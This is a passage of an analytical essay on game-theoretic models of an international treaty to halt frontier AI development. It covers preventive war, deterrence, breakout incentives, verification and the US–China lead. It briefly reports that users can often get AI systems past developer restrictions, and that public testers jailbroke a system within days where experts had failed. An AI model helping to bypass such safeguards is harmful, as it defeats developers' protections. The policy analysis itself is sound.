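States already keep their nuclear systems partly disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they could do this more thoroughly to protect against cyberattacks. Radio messages could use strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. A cyberattack that disabled the command system would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would need to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

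A state without advanced AI would have plenty of other ways to preserve its deterrent:

- It could add decoys, or choose routes and timings at random. No AI can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private.
- It could get around missile defences with hypersonic missiles, or with weapons in orbit that change course unpredictably. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.
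- It could move its missile submarines out of the ocean altogether. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
- It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

Several of these measures would make the world more dangerous, and Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new risks. For example, a government that hid nuclear devices in foreign cities would deter an attack but also create a serious risk of accidents and theft.

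Fearon also expects the shift to be slow. Even if an AI system designed a brilliant weapon, people would have to build factories to produce it, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use it. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information, and better analysis does not remove those conflicts. He thinks the most important military effect may come from using AGI to make a country's defence industry far more efficient, which would depend more on the country's politics and institutions than on AI. A rival would have time to see the shift coming and adapt.

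This part of Fearon's argument is easier to challenge. Cyberweapons don't require factories, and future robots might build factories faster than people can. He concedes that an AI that could find every enemy intrusion while also disabling the enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while.

### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Fearon focuses mostly on whether one state could conquer another, or coerce it over vital interests. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize less important territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can hold out even if its conventional forces are weaker.

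His position is therefore compatible with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state with superintelligence might win many disputes where its opponent was unwilling to risk a nuclear war. For a halt treaty, this means p2 depends on the stakes. Nuclear weapons may keep it close to where it is now if national survival is at stake, but AI could move it much further in disputes over trade, influence in Asia or control of future technology.

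Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or take over their minds, and says that nuclear deterrence might then be a minor worry. He sets such possibilities aside because the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately if one allows AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics. He also offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a fair objection to confidence in Fearon's conclusion, but it applies equally to Delaney's estimate of more than 50%.

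### How likely is a preventive attack?

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war is low. They found that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In the bargaining model, a state with a monopoly becomes the declining state as soon as others begin to catch up. A leader that halts before reaching AGI would have no monopoly to defend, so it would avoid the situation that Burdette and Demelash find more dangerous, but it could still fear a rival that continued.

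There are practical reasons to expect few attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter each other from racing by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But if an intelligence explosion were visible, they argue, a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile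 crisis.

Mueller argues that the true size of the shift matters less than what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that AGI can't disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared being disarmed could still attack. So p2 in the model should be the declining state's estimate. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led a government into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders could conceivably feel the same if they were about to lose the race decisively. Or they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

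He thinks major wars are easier to deter than small or deniable attacks, such as subtle sabotage or the assassination of researchers. A government that expects to escape blame has little reason to fear retaliation. But the attacks that are easiest to hide will probably do the least damage.

Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. Trump did the opposite when he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, and points out an awkward implication. If leaders' belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, people who explain the technology to governments could increase the danger. Campaigners for a halt treaty have this problem too, since they need governments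 to take superintelligence seriously. They can at least emphasise that it might be uncontrollable, which gives rivals less reason to fear that whoever owns it will dominate everyone else.

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and they went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because its progress is hard to observe. She therefore favours developing AGI quickly, with enough openness for other governments to follow its progress. AGI might then help them forecast how a crisis would unfold and avoid misreading each other. Brundage disagrees in the same volume, arguing that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

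On Kreps's view, a halt could prolong the dangerous period. But much of the benefit she describes comes from observing a rival's progress, and a halt with good inspections could also provide that. A unilateral halt by A would not include inspections of B, so A would still face the uncertainty she worries about unless B agreed to open its facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take no side on whether AI development should go faster or slower. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course development takes.

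### The competing views in the earlier example

Fearon doesn't give a value for p2, but he argues, in effect, that nuclear weapons put a ceiling on it. The next table uses 0.6 for his view and 0.95 for a decisive advantage. As before, p1 is 0.5, c is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, and the shift happens within a year. Each entry is the declining state's total expected payoff, out of 20.

| Power after the shift (p2) | Fights now | Waits, rising state has the bargaining power | Waits, declining state has the bargaining power |
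|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 1 | 3.9 |

If nuclear weapons cap p2 at 0.6, the declining state fights if it expects the rising state to dictate terms after the shift, and otherwise it waits. If p2 is 0.95, it fights regardless of who would have the bargaining power. Fearon's ceiling therefore makes a peaceful bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Slow adoption makes the bargain much easier to sustain. The next table shows how many years the rise in power must take for the bargain to hold. The last column assumes, as in the previous section, that the rising state concedes everything until its power stops growing.

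| Power after the shift (p2) | Rising state has the bargaining power | Declining state has the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | At least 4 years | Any speed |
| 0.95 | At least 15 years | At least 7 years |

Mueller assumes that economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Integration that slow could preserve the bargain in every case for a shift to 0.6, but probably not for a shift to 0.95, at least if the rising state could dictate terms.

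The tables assume that each year of fighting does each side damage worth only a tenth of the stakes, which is far too low for a nuclear war. If the damage to each side rises to about 0.21, a bargain can survive a one-year jump to 0.95 when the declining state has the bargaining power. At 0.45, the bargain survives even if the rising state dictates terms, because fighting is nearly worthless. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that open war is unlikely. Covert sabotage might do each side much less damage than 0.1, but would also be less likely to settle the dispute.

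A declining state may also be unsure whether the jump to 0.95 will happen at all. With c back at 0.1, it waits if it puts the chance below about 51% and expects to have the bargaining power. If it expects the rising state to have the bargaining power, the threshold is about 8%. A government that shared Delaney's estimate could therefore be close to the threshold for fighting even if it expected to have the bargaining power, while one that agreed with his sceptical reader would be close only if it expected the rising state to have it. Delaney's estimate also assumes that one country alone has developed superintelligence. If a rival thought there was a 60% chance of that, and a 55% chance that a decisive advantage would follow, the combined chance would be 33%.

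### Could the stronger state promise restraint?

A rival has less reason to act early if it believes the leader's promise not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest name two main problems with such a promise. The power shift problem is that today's penalties for breaking it may look trivial once the leader is much stronger, and the type shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. A larger penalty could solve the first problem, but evidence of good intentions today does little to solve the second.

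They compare several ways of making the promise credible. A government could spend money or give something up to show goodwill, but an aggressive government would do the same. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one would gain another 30 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government might give up something worth 8 to reassure its rivals. An aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone, so it would give up 8 too, and rivals would learn nothing.

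A government that "ties its hands" incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty of more than 30 would deter even the aggressive government. Governments usually tie their hands by making public promises. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could strengthen these promises by requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one. The Defense Department could also stop using an exemption that lets it hide its most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress.

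A more speculative proposal is to put something valuable under another country's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. In the running example with p2 at 0.95, the loss would have to be worth between 22% and 37% of the entire stakes every year, depending on who had the bargaining power. Congress seems unlikely to agree to risk that much. A country with a decisive advantage might also be able to take the chips back by force before the host could destroy them.

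Foreclosure guarantees would make abuse of the advantage impossible or extremely difficult. Developers could remove the capabilities that a decisive advantage would require, or train their systems to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest see serious obstacles to both:

- Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability.
- Users can often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
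- A rival would have to verify how the known systems behave, and also that no secret ones exist.
- Civilian research done with AI could lead to new weapons, even if the AI refused to design any.
- A safe system might help to build a successor without the same restrictions.

These measures would probably not be enough against a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Real rivals are likely to be much less certain. If a rival saw a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 70% chance that the United States would then abuse the advantage, the chance of all three would be 34%. That is below the 51% threshold in the example but well above the 8% one. To get below 8%, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse was about 16% instead of 70%. That would still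 be hard, but far easier than offering complete certainty.

Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that a rival could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. Government promises might not be enough either, because private companies build the most capable American systems. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A rival could therefore see a company's breakthrough as a threat from the government, even if the government had little to do with it.

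Patell and Guest consider only the case in which the United States is ahead and still developing AI. If the United States halted while China continued, China could become the state that had to promise restraint, and it would face the same two problems. Making a binding promise might be even harder for China than for the United States, because China has no independent legislature that could punish its leaders for breaking their word.

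## Treaties that limit future power: when they hold and when a party breaks out

A halt treaty would stop either state from gaining the extra power that makes promises of restraint hard to believe. Fearon's standard case leaves out this kind of bargain, but it is examined in Chadefaux's 2011 paper, the source of the two-period game mentioned earlier. In the paper's main result, the states never fight, but the model assumes that neither can cheat.

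### Why a rising state would give up future power

Chadefaux lets each offer divide military resources, as well as the disputed territory, between the two states. A state's chance of winning a war in the next period depends on its share of these resources. He proves that the states never fight in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

The proof relies on an offer that the proposing state can always make, which is to leave the resources where they are and divide the territory according to each side's current chance of winning a war. This offer in effect freezes the balance of power. It gives both sides at least as much as they could expect from a war and avoids the losses of fighting. Since the other side will always accept it, the proposer has no reason to make an offer that leads to war.

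In the running example, a state's power would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 within a year. If the rising state lets this happen, its rival attacks first, and each gets 8 out of a possible 20. If power stays at 0.5, they can agree on any split that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6 a year, which is worth between 8 and 12 of the same 20. The rising state therefore gives up an advantage it could not have reached in peace.

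The rising state doesn't have to give up all of its growth. If the declining state will have the bargaining power later, it will tolerate a rise to about 0.73, provided that it gets everything in the first year. The rising state then gets 12 in total, the same as its best result under a complete freeze. It can't get more, because the declining state must always receive at least the 8 it would get by fighting. A cap that allows some growth can therefore prevent war as well as a freeze can, though preventing a catastrophe might require a tighter limit.

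This reason for restraint depends on the rival's ability to attack. If fighting could do nuclear-scale damage, the rival would tolerate even a very large jump in power, and the rising state could carry on. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war over AI is unlikely, the rising state would need another reason to sign, such as its own fear of catastrophe or a concession from the rival.

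States have sometimes limited their own power without a treaty. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept his country's fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that quietly decides not to build something leaves little evidence. This is plausible, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to test.

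### When states cannot trade power so easily

Some sources of power, such as soldiers' experience or AI researchers' knowledge of a better algorithm, are hard to give up. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill and knowledge usually have to be combined with material resources, and a state can compensate for greater skill by giving up more of those resources. A halt treaty could likewise lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved.

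Some sources of power come only in large units, like a country's first nuclear weapon. Suppose a state can either keep an AI programme that will raise its power from 0.5 to 0.9 or dismantle it and fall to 0.3. If it keeps the programme, its rival attacks. If it dismantles the programme, the rival's power rises to 0.7, and the state itself has reason to attack if it expects the rival to dictate terms. Limits that states can adjust in small steps avoid this problem, unless a small step across some threshold sets off an intelligence explosion.

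Limiting power is harder when the same thing provides both benefits and power, as territory does when its population can serve in an army. Fearon modelled this case in 1996, in the later work that Powell discussed. Every concession in his model makes the state that grants it weaker in the next round, whereas in Chadefaux's main model a state can surrender military resources and keep its share of the territory. War still never happens in Fearon's model, because the stronger side keeps each demand small enough that the other would rather grant it than fight.

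Chadefaux shows that Fearon's result depends on both sides being equally patient. In an invented example, A and B divide a territory twice, and A makes the offers. Each has an even chance of winning a war in the first round, and a war costs each of them 0.05. A is in decline, so if it holds a share x of the territory after the first round, its chance of winning a war in the second is only x³. If both care equally about the two rounds, A can take 65% in the first. Over both rounds A then gets about 0.97 and B about 1.03, more than the 0.95 each could expect from a war. But if B cares only about the first round, it will concede no more than 55%. A would then get about 0.77 in total, less than it expects from a war, so it fights.

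The dangerous combination is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. Chadefaux tentatively suggests that a declining autocracy and a rising democracy could fit this description. Chinese leaders might see their own situation this way if the United States were winning the AI race. Chadefaux warns, though, that nobody can observe a state's discount rate directly.

AI chips provide both benefits and power, since they can run profitable services or train a more dangerous system. Scher and colleagues try to separate the two with a treaty that lets existing applications continue but bans large new training runs. To the extent that this works, the treaty resembles Chadefaux's main model more than Fearon's. The separation can't be complete, because much of the money companies hope to make depends on better models.

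A state that gives up power to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against everyone else. Chadefaux gives a three-state example in which this leads to war even with complete information. For AI, Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt on others, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to bring in or restrain nearly every other state.

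Domestic politics can also obstruct these treaties. In 1930, Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a naval agreement that many on the right considered treasonous, and he was later the target of an assassination attempt. A later government may also repudiate an earlier one's agreement. But a 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

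### When a party complies

In Chadefaux's model, an agreed limit on resources stays in force until the next round. A real treaty lasts only while each party prefers to keep it. Suppose that complying is worth V to a party, and that it is considering a breakout, meaning a return to forbidden AI development. Let π be the chance that the breakout succeeds before anyone detects it, G the gain from success, and d the payoff after a failed attempt. The party complies if

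V ≥ πG + (1 − π)d.

If V is 50, G is 90 and d is 30, the right-hand side is 30 + 60π, so the party complies as long as π is at most one third. In general, the limit on π is (V − d)/(G − d), and the next table shows how it changes.

| Case | V | G | d | Highest π at which the party complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Treaty is worth more | 60 | 90 | 30 | 50% |
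| Failure is worse | 50 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Success brings a far larger prize | 50 | 300 | 30 | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a government that believed superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage would comply only if it thought detection was almost certain.

Under this condition, the treaty's durability also depends on its terms. Suppose that A and B divide a total of 100 and both face the starting values for G and d. With an even split, each complies if π is at most 33%. If A gets 60 and B gets 40, A complies if π is at most 50%, but B breaks out if π is above 17%. A leader that bargains too hard may therefore give its rival more reason to break the treaty. In practice, G and d would differ between the two states, so the most durable split need not be even.

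Suspicion makes compliance less attractive. Suppose a party thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side is already cheating, in which case complying would yield only 10. Complying is then worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, and the highest tolerable π falls from 33% to 20%, assuming the value of the party's own breakout stays the same. If it puts the chance of cheating at 50%, complying is worth only 30, the same as a failed breakout, so any chance of success would tempt it to break out. A treaty could collapse this way even if both parties had complied.

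### What determines the chance of a successful breakout

Secrecy takes away a rival's chance to respond to a military investment. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. If a state can hide such an investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Inspections can therefore help a state that is not secretly arming by keeping its rival's suspicion below the level that would trigger an attack.

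A secret project's chance of success depends on how long it takes and how good the inspectors are. Suppose the chance that inspectors or intelligence agencies find the project is h every month, and that they can stop it as soon as they do. A project that needs T months then succeeds with probability π = (1 − h)^T. The next table shows how long a breakout must take to keep π at or below one third.

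| Monthly chance of detection | Shortest breakout time at which a party complies |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 5 months |
| 50% | 1.6 months |

If the other parties needed four months to stop a project after discovering it, each of these times would have to be four months longer.

#### Better algorithms under a compute cap

Algorithmic progress shortens the breakout time even if nobody acquires another chip. Suppose a hidden cluster of chips would need 36 months to train a forbidden system when the treaty begins. At the threefold annual rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a project started after one year would need 12 months, and one started after two years would need four. With a 10% monthly chance of detection, π, the chance of finishing undetected, would rise from about 2% to 28% and then to 66%. The treaty would look very secure at first, but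 a party would have reason to break it after little more than a year.

After four years of such progress, the 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored facility could do the work of about 1,300 today. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they find such monitoring morally objectionable.

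Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret could make the treaty's limits obsolete with little warning. To help enforce the treaty's restrictions on research, inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

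#### Stored chips and the time needed to rebuild

A party could break out faster if it already had the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would be insufficient, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also expect voluntary declarations to help little, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

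The most secure option would be to dismantle existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Over ten years, even a 1% monthly chance of detection would keep π just under one third. But dismantling would end the safe uses of AI that make the treaty more attractive to sign. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under monitoring instead. They acknowledge that this may leave other countries little time to respond to an open breakout.

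A government could break out openly by expelling the inspectors and restarting its data centres. π would then depend on how quickly the other parties could restart their own data centres or disrupt its project. Keeping monitored chips in working order would let that government restart sooner, but it would let the other parties do the same.

### How much inspection states will accept

More inspection lowers π, but it can also expose a state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify this as the main obstacle to arms control. They begin with the same puzzle as Fearon, which is why two states arm against each other when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. Each state has to see enough of what the other is doing to be sure it is complying, but a state that sees too much may learn how to defeat the other. In their main model only one side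 may arm, but they report in an appendix that the main results also hold when both may.

An invented example shows how these needs can conflict. A breakout succeeds 80% of the time with no inspection, and this chance falls linearly to zero at full inspection. Inspection also exposes the party's secrets, which lowers its payoff in proportion to the level of inspection, by 10 at the maximum. The other numbers are the starting values in the table above, and the party would get 40 without a treaty. It complies once inspection reaches about 74% of the maximum, and it would accept even full inspection, so a treaty is possible. If full inspection instead lowers its payoff by 15, the party complies only once inspection reaches about 85%, but it would prefer no treaty to anything above 67%. No level of inspection would then work, although both sides would benefit from a halt if they could trust each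 other.

### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. They apply the theory to AI in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, and conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine the systems closely. But AI is part of so many other activities that doing so could reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

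Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a reactor without learning much about the country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology has narrow uses and its own facilities. To verify limits on AI models, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

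Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to make military AI easier to recognise. Governments could require it to run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to carry technical markers that civilian systems lack. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in remote underground silos, while civilian agencies continued to launch large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Nobody made these choices to help inspectors, but they made missiles easy to tell apart from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set similar standards for AI.

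Such a cartel would regulate weapons while frontier development continued, so it would not replace a halt. A halt treaty may also avoid part of the problem they describe. If it bans all training above a certain size, inspectors have to know how large a training run is and whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, but not whether the run is military or civilian. Inspections could still expose secrets, since the same data centres may hold sensitive commercial or military work.

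Vaynman and Volpe also expect major AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies have commercial reasons to publicise them. But under a halt treaty, a company or government that made a forbidden breakthrough would want to hide it, so inspectors would lose one of the easiest ways to follow a rival's progress.

### How the verification proposals respond

Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that frontier training currently needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could follow new chips through the supply chain and look for old ones through purchase records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. The United States and China would each continue to gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international body. Combining several imperfect methods can improve the chance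 of detection. If four independent methods each had a 5% chance of finding a secret project in a given month, at least one would find it about 19% of the time. In practice the chance could be lower, because all four might miss the same well-hidden site.

Better hardware could reduce the need for intrusive inspection. In *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a proposed security processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done. In principle, it could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without showing inspectors the algorithm. Rival blocs might not trust a processor designed by the other, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply one and that the device would lock if the two disagreed.

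Remote checks would take time to develop. Scher and colleagues consider them immature and argue that even with them, inspectors would need to know where the chips were. Their proposed treaty therefore begins with physical access, the stage when transparency and security conflict most.

### Which agreement gives the first defector the smallest advantage?

Aarne and Petrie also offer a test of whether an agreement would last. They assume that once one side detects a violation, it abandons the treaty too and both sides race. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth zero. Neither side gains by breaking the treaty if

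U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1,

where U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins. This is the earlier compliance condition with d set to zero, and with G reduced to allow for the risk of catastrophe.

If winning is worth 1.5, losing to a rival is worth zero, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that good verification could keep the chance below this level. The threshold drops to 56% if winning is worth 2, and to about 68% if winning is still worth 1.5 but losing is worth 0.3.

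In this model, even instant detection may not deter a breakout, because the two sides would still race and the defector would have about a 50% chance of winning. If winning is worth 3 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a party gains by breaking out when its chance of winning is above 37%. To deter it, the other parties would have to threaten something worse than a race, such as sanctions or sabotage.

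A high enough risk of catastrophe makes defection pointless whatever the chance of winning. By their formula, this happens when P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), or one third if winning is worth 1.5. (The paper gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from the formula unless winning is worth exactly 2.)

The test helps compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, monitors report what the chips are doing but don't prevent forbidden uses. A violator gains little if the other side notices quickly and responds in kind. But both sides still have many unrestricted chips, so they could begin a very fast and dangerous race if the agreement collapses. Aarne and Petrie note that the fear of such a race might discourage violations.

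In a ruleset agreement, the hardware blocks forbidden uses. This makes violations harder, but a state that got around the restrictions could race while its rivals' chips stayed locked. The first defector could therefore have a better chance of winning than under verification alone, so verification alone is better by this measure if detection is fast. A ruleset might still be better if the parties trusted its security and expected a slow response to violations.

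The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from staying out and 1 from an equal treaty, so it would refuse. It would join if the laggard offered a concession worth slightly more than 0.08. If the risk of catastrophe were 17%, it would join without a concession.

### Ending the treaty or leaving it

A party may want the halt to end because AI has become safe to develop, or because it no longer thinks the treaty serves its interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies both kinds of exit for a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the treaty. Finke found that the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed mostly regulate how a dissatisfied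 state can leave, and that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

A good relaxation condition should reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify. It should also leave governments enough control over their own affairs, and preferably follow a method that has worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, but every candidate has drawbacks:

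- A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could use the final months to prepare for a race.
- A council of experts could judge whether development had become safe, but governments might weigh the risks differently and object to losing control of the decision.
- A period without serious AI accidents would be fairly easy to measure, but it would reveal little about more powerful systems. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause accidents on purpose.
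- A joint global AI project could develop the technology cautiously, but a state whose participation was required could keep the treaty in force by refusing to join.

Technical tests have similar limits. Finke cites work by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first result to relax a treaty's restrictions would have done so too soon.

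Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the treaty. If the parties could not agree on these by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. However, complying becomes less valuable as the end approaches, because a party that breaks out gives up fewer years of the others' restraint. A party that expected no extension might break out early to get ahead of the others.

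#### Why four months' notice?

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre, in which case the members should be able to resume development in time to stay ahead. According to the figures he uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Four months' notice is relatively short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

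The calculation assumes a cap roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Scher and colleagues propose a far lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, so an outsider might need only a small facility, which it could build much faster. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be shorter.

A short notice period helps protect the members against outsiders but gives them less protection from each other. If China announced its withdrawal, the United States would have only four months to restart its own programme or offer better terms. China would have the same four months if the United States withdrew. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, although Japan eventually left it.

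The right to withdraw gives each member an outside option, so for as long as the treaty lasts, each must get at least what it would get by leaving. Suppose A and B each get 50 from the treaty and would get 40 by leaving. If progress in permitted research later raised what B would get by leaving to 60, B could demand 60 to stay. If A could also get 60 by leaving, no division of the treaty's total of 100 could keep both in.

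## How the length of a unilateral halt affects terms and stability

The length of A's halt matters because B keeps developing AI in the meantime. As B catches up, its fallback improves relative to A's, which changes the terms B will accept. Power also shifts from A to B, which affects whether a treaty would last. How soon these effects become serious depends on how far ahead A is when it stops.

### The size of the American lead

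Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems into one index of capability. Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of this index, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap could reach nine months.

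Government testers have produced similar figures. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The UK estimate covers only cybersecurity tasks.

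Percentage gaps depend heavily on the test, and other measures make the lead look almost negligible. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on benchmark scores. On LiveBench, the ranking Bloomberg cited, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Stanford University's AI Index had declared in the spring that the gap had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. But Tom's Hardware reported a wider gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's 65.

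A lead in months is more useful here because it measures how long B would need to reach the point where A stopped, but it is still imprecise. The top score on the Epoch AI index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months correspond to about eight points. Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, but their error ranges overlapped.

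The gap between public models may also understate the American lead. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in-house. If American companies held each model back for three months, a seven-month gap between public models would mean a ten-month gap between internal ones.

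Governments may act on crude impressions of their lead. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that American anxiety about China doesn't follow the benchmarks. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. A government that underestimated its lead would probably end a halt too early.

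### A's share month by month

Suppose A halts with a seven-month lead and B closes one month of it every month. A's fallback starts 20 above B's, and this gap shrinks in proportion to the lead. By the gap rule, A's share of a treaty worth 100 after t months is

50 + ½ × 20 × (7 − t)/7, or about 60 − 1.43t.

A would get 60 at the start and 50 after seven months, when B catches up. After ten and a half months, B would be three and a half months ahead and A would get 45.

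B therefore gains about 1.4 points for every month it stalls. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, it loses only about 0.3 points by waiting a month for a share of 40. B would settle early only if it lost more from delay than it gained, perhaps because it feared an accident or needed sanctions relief.

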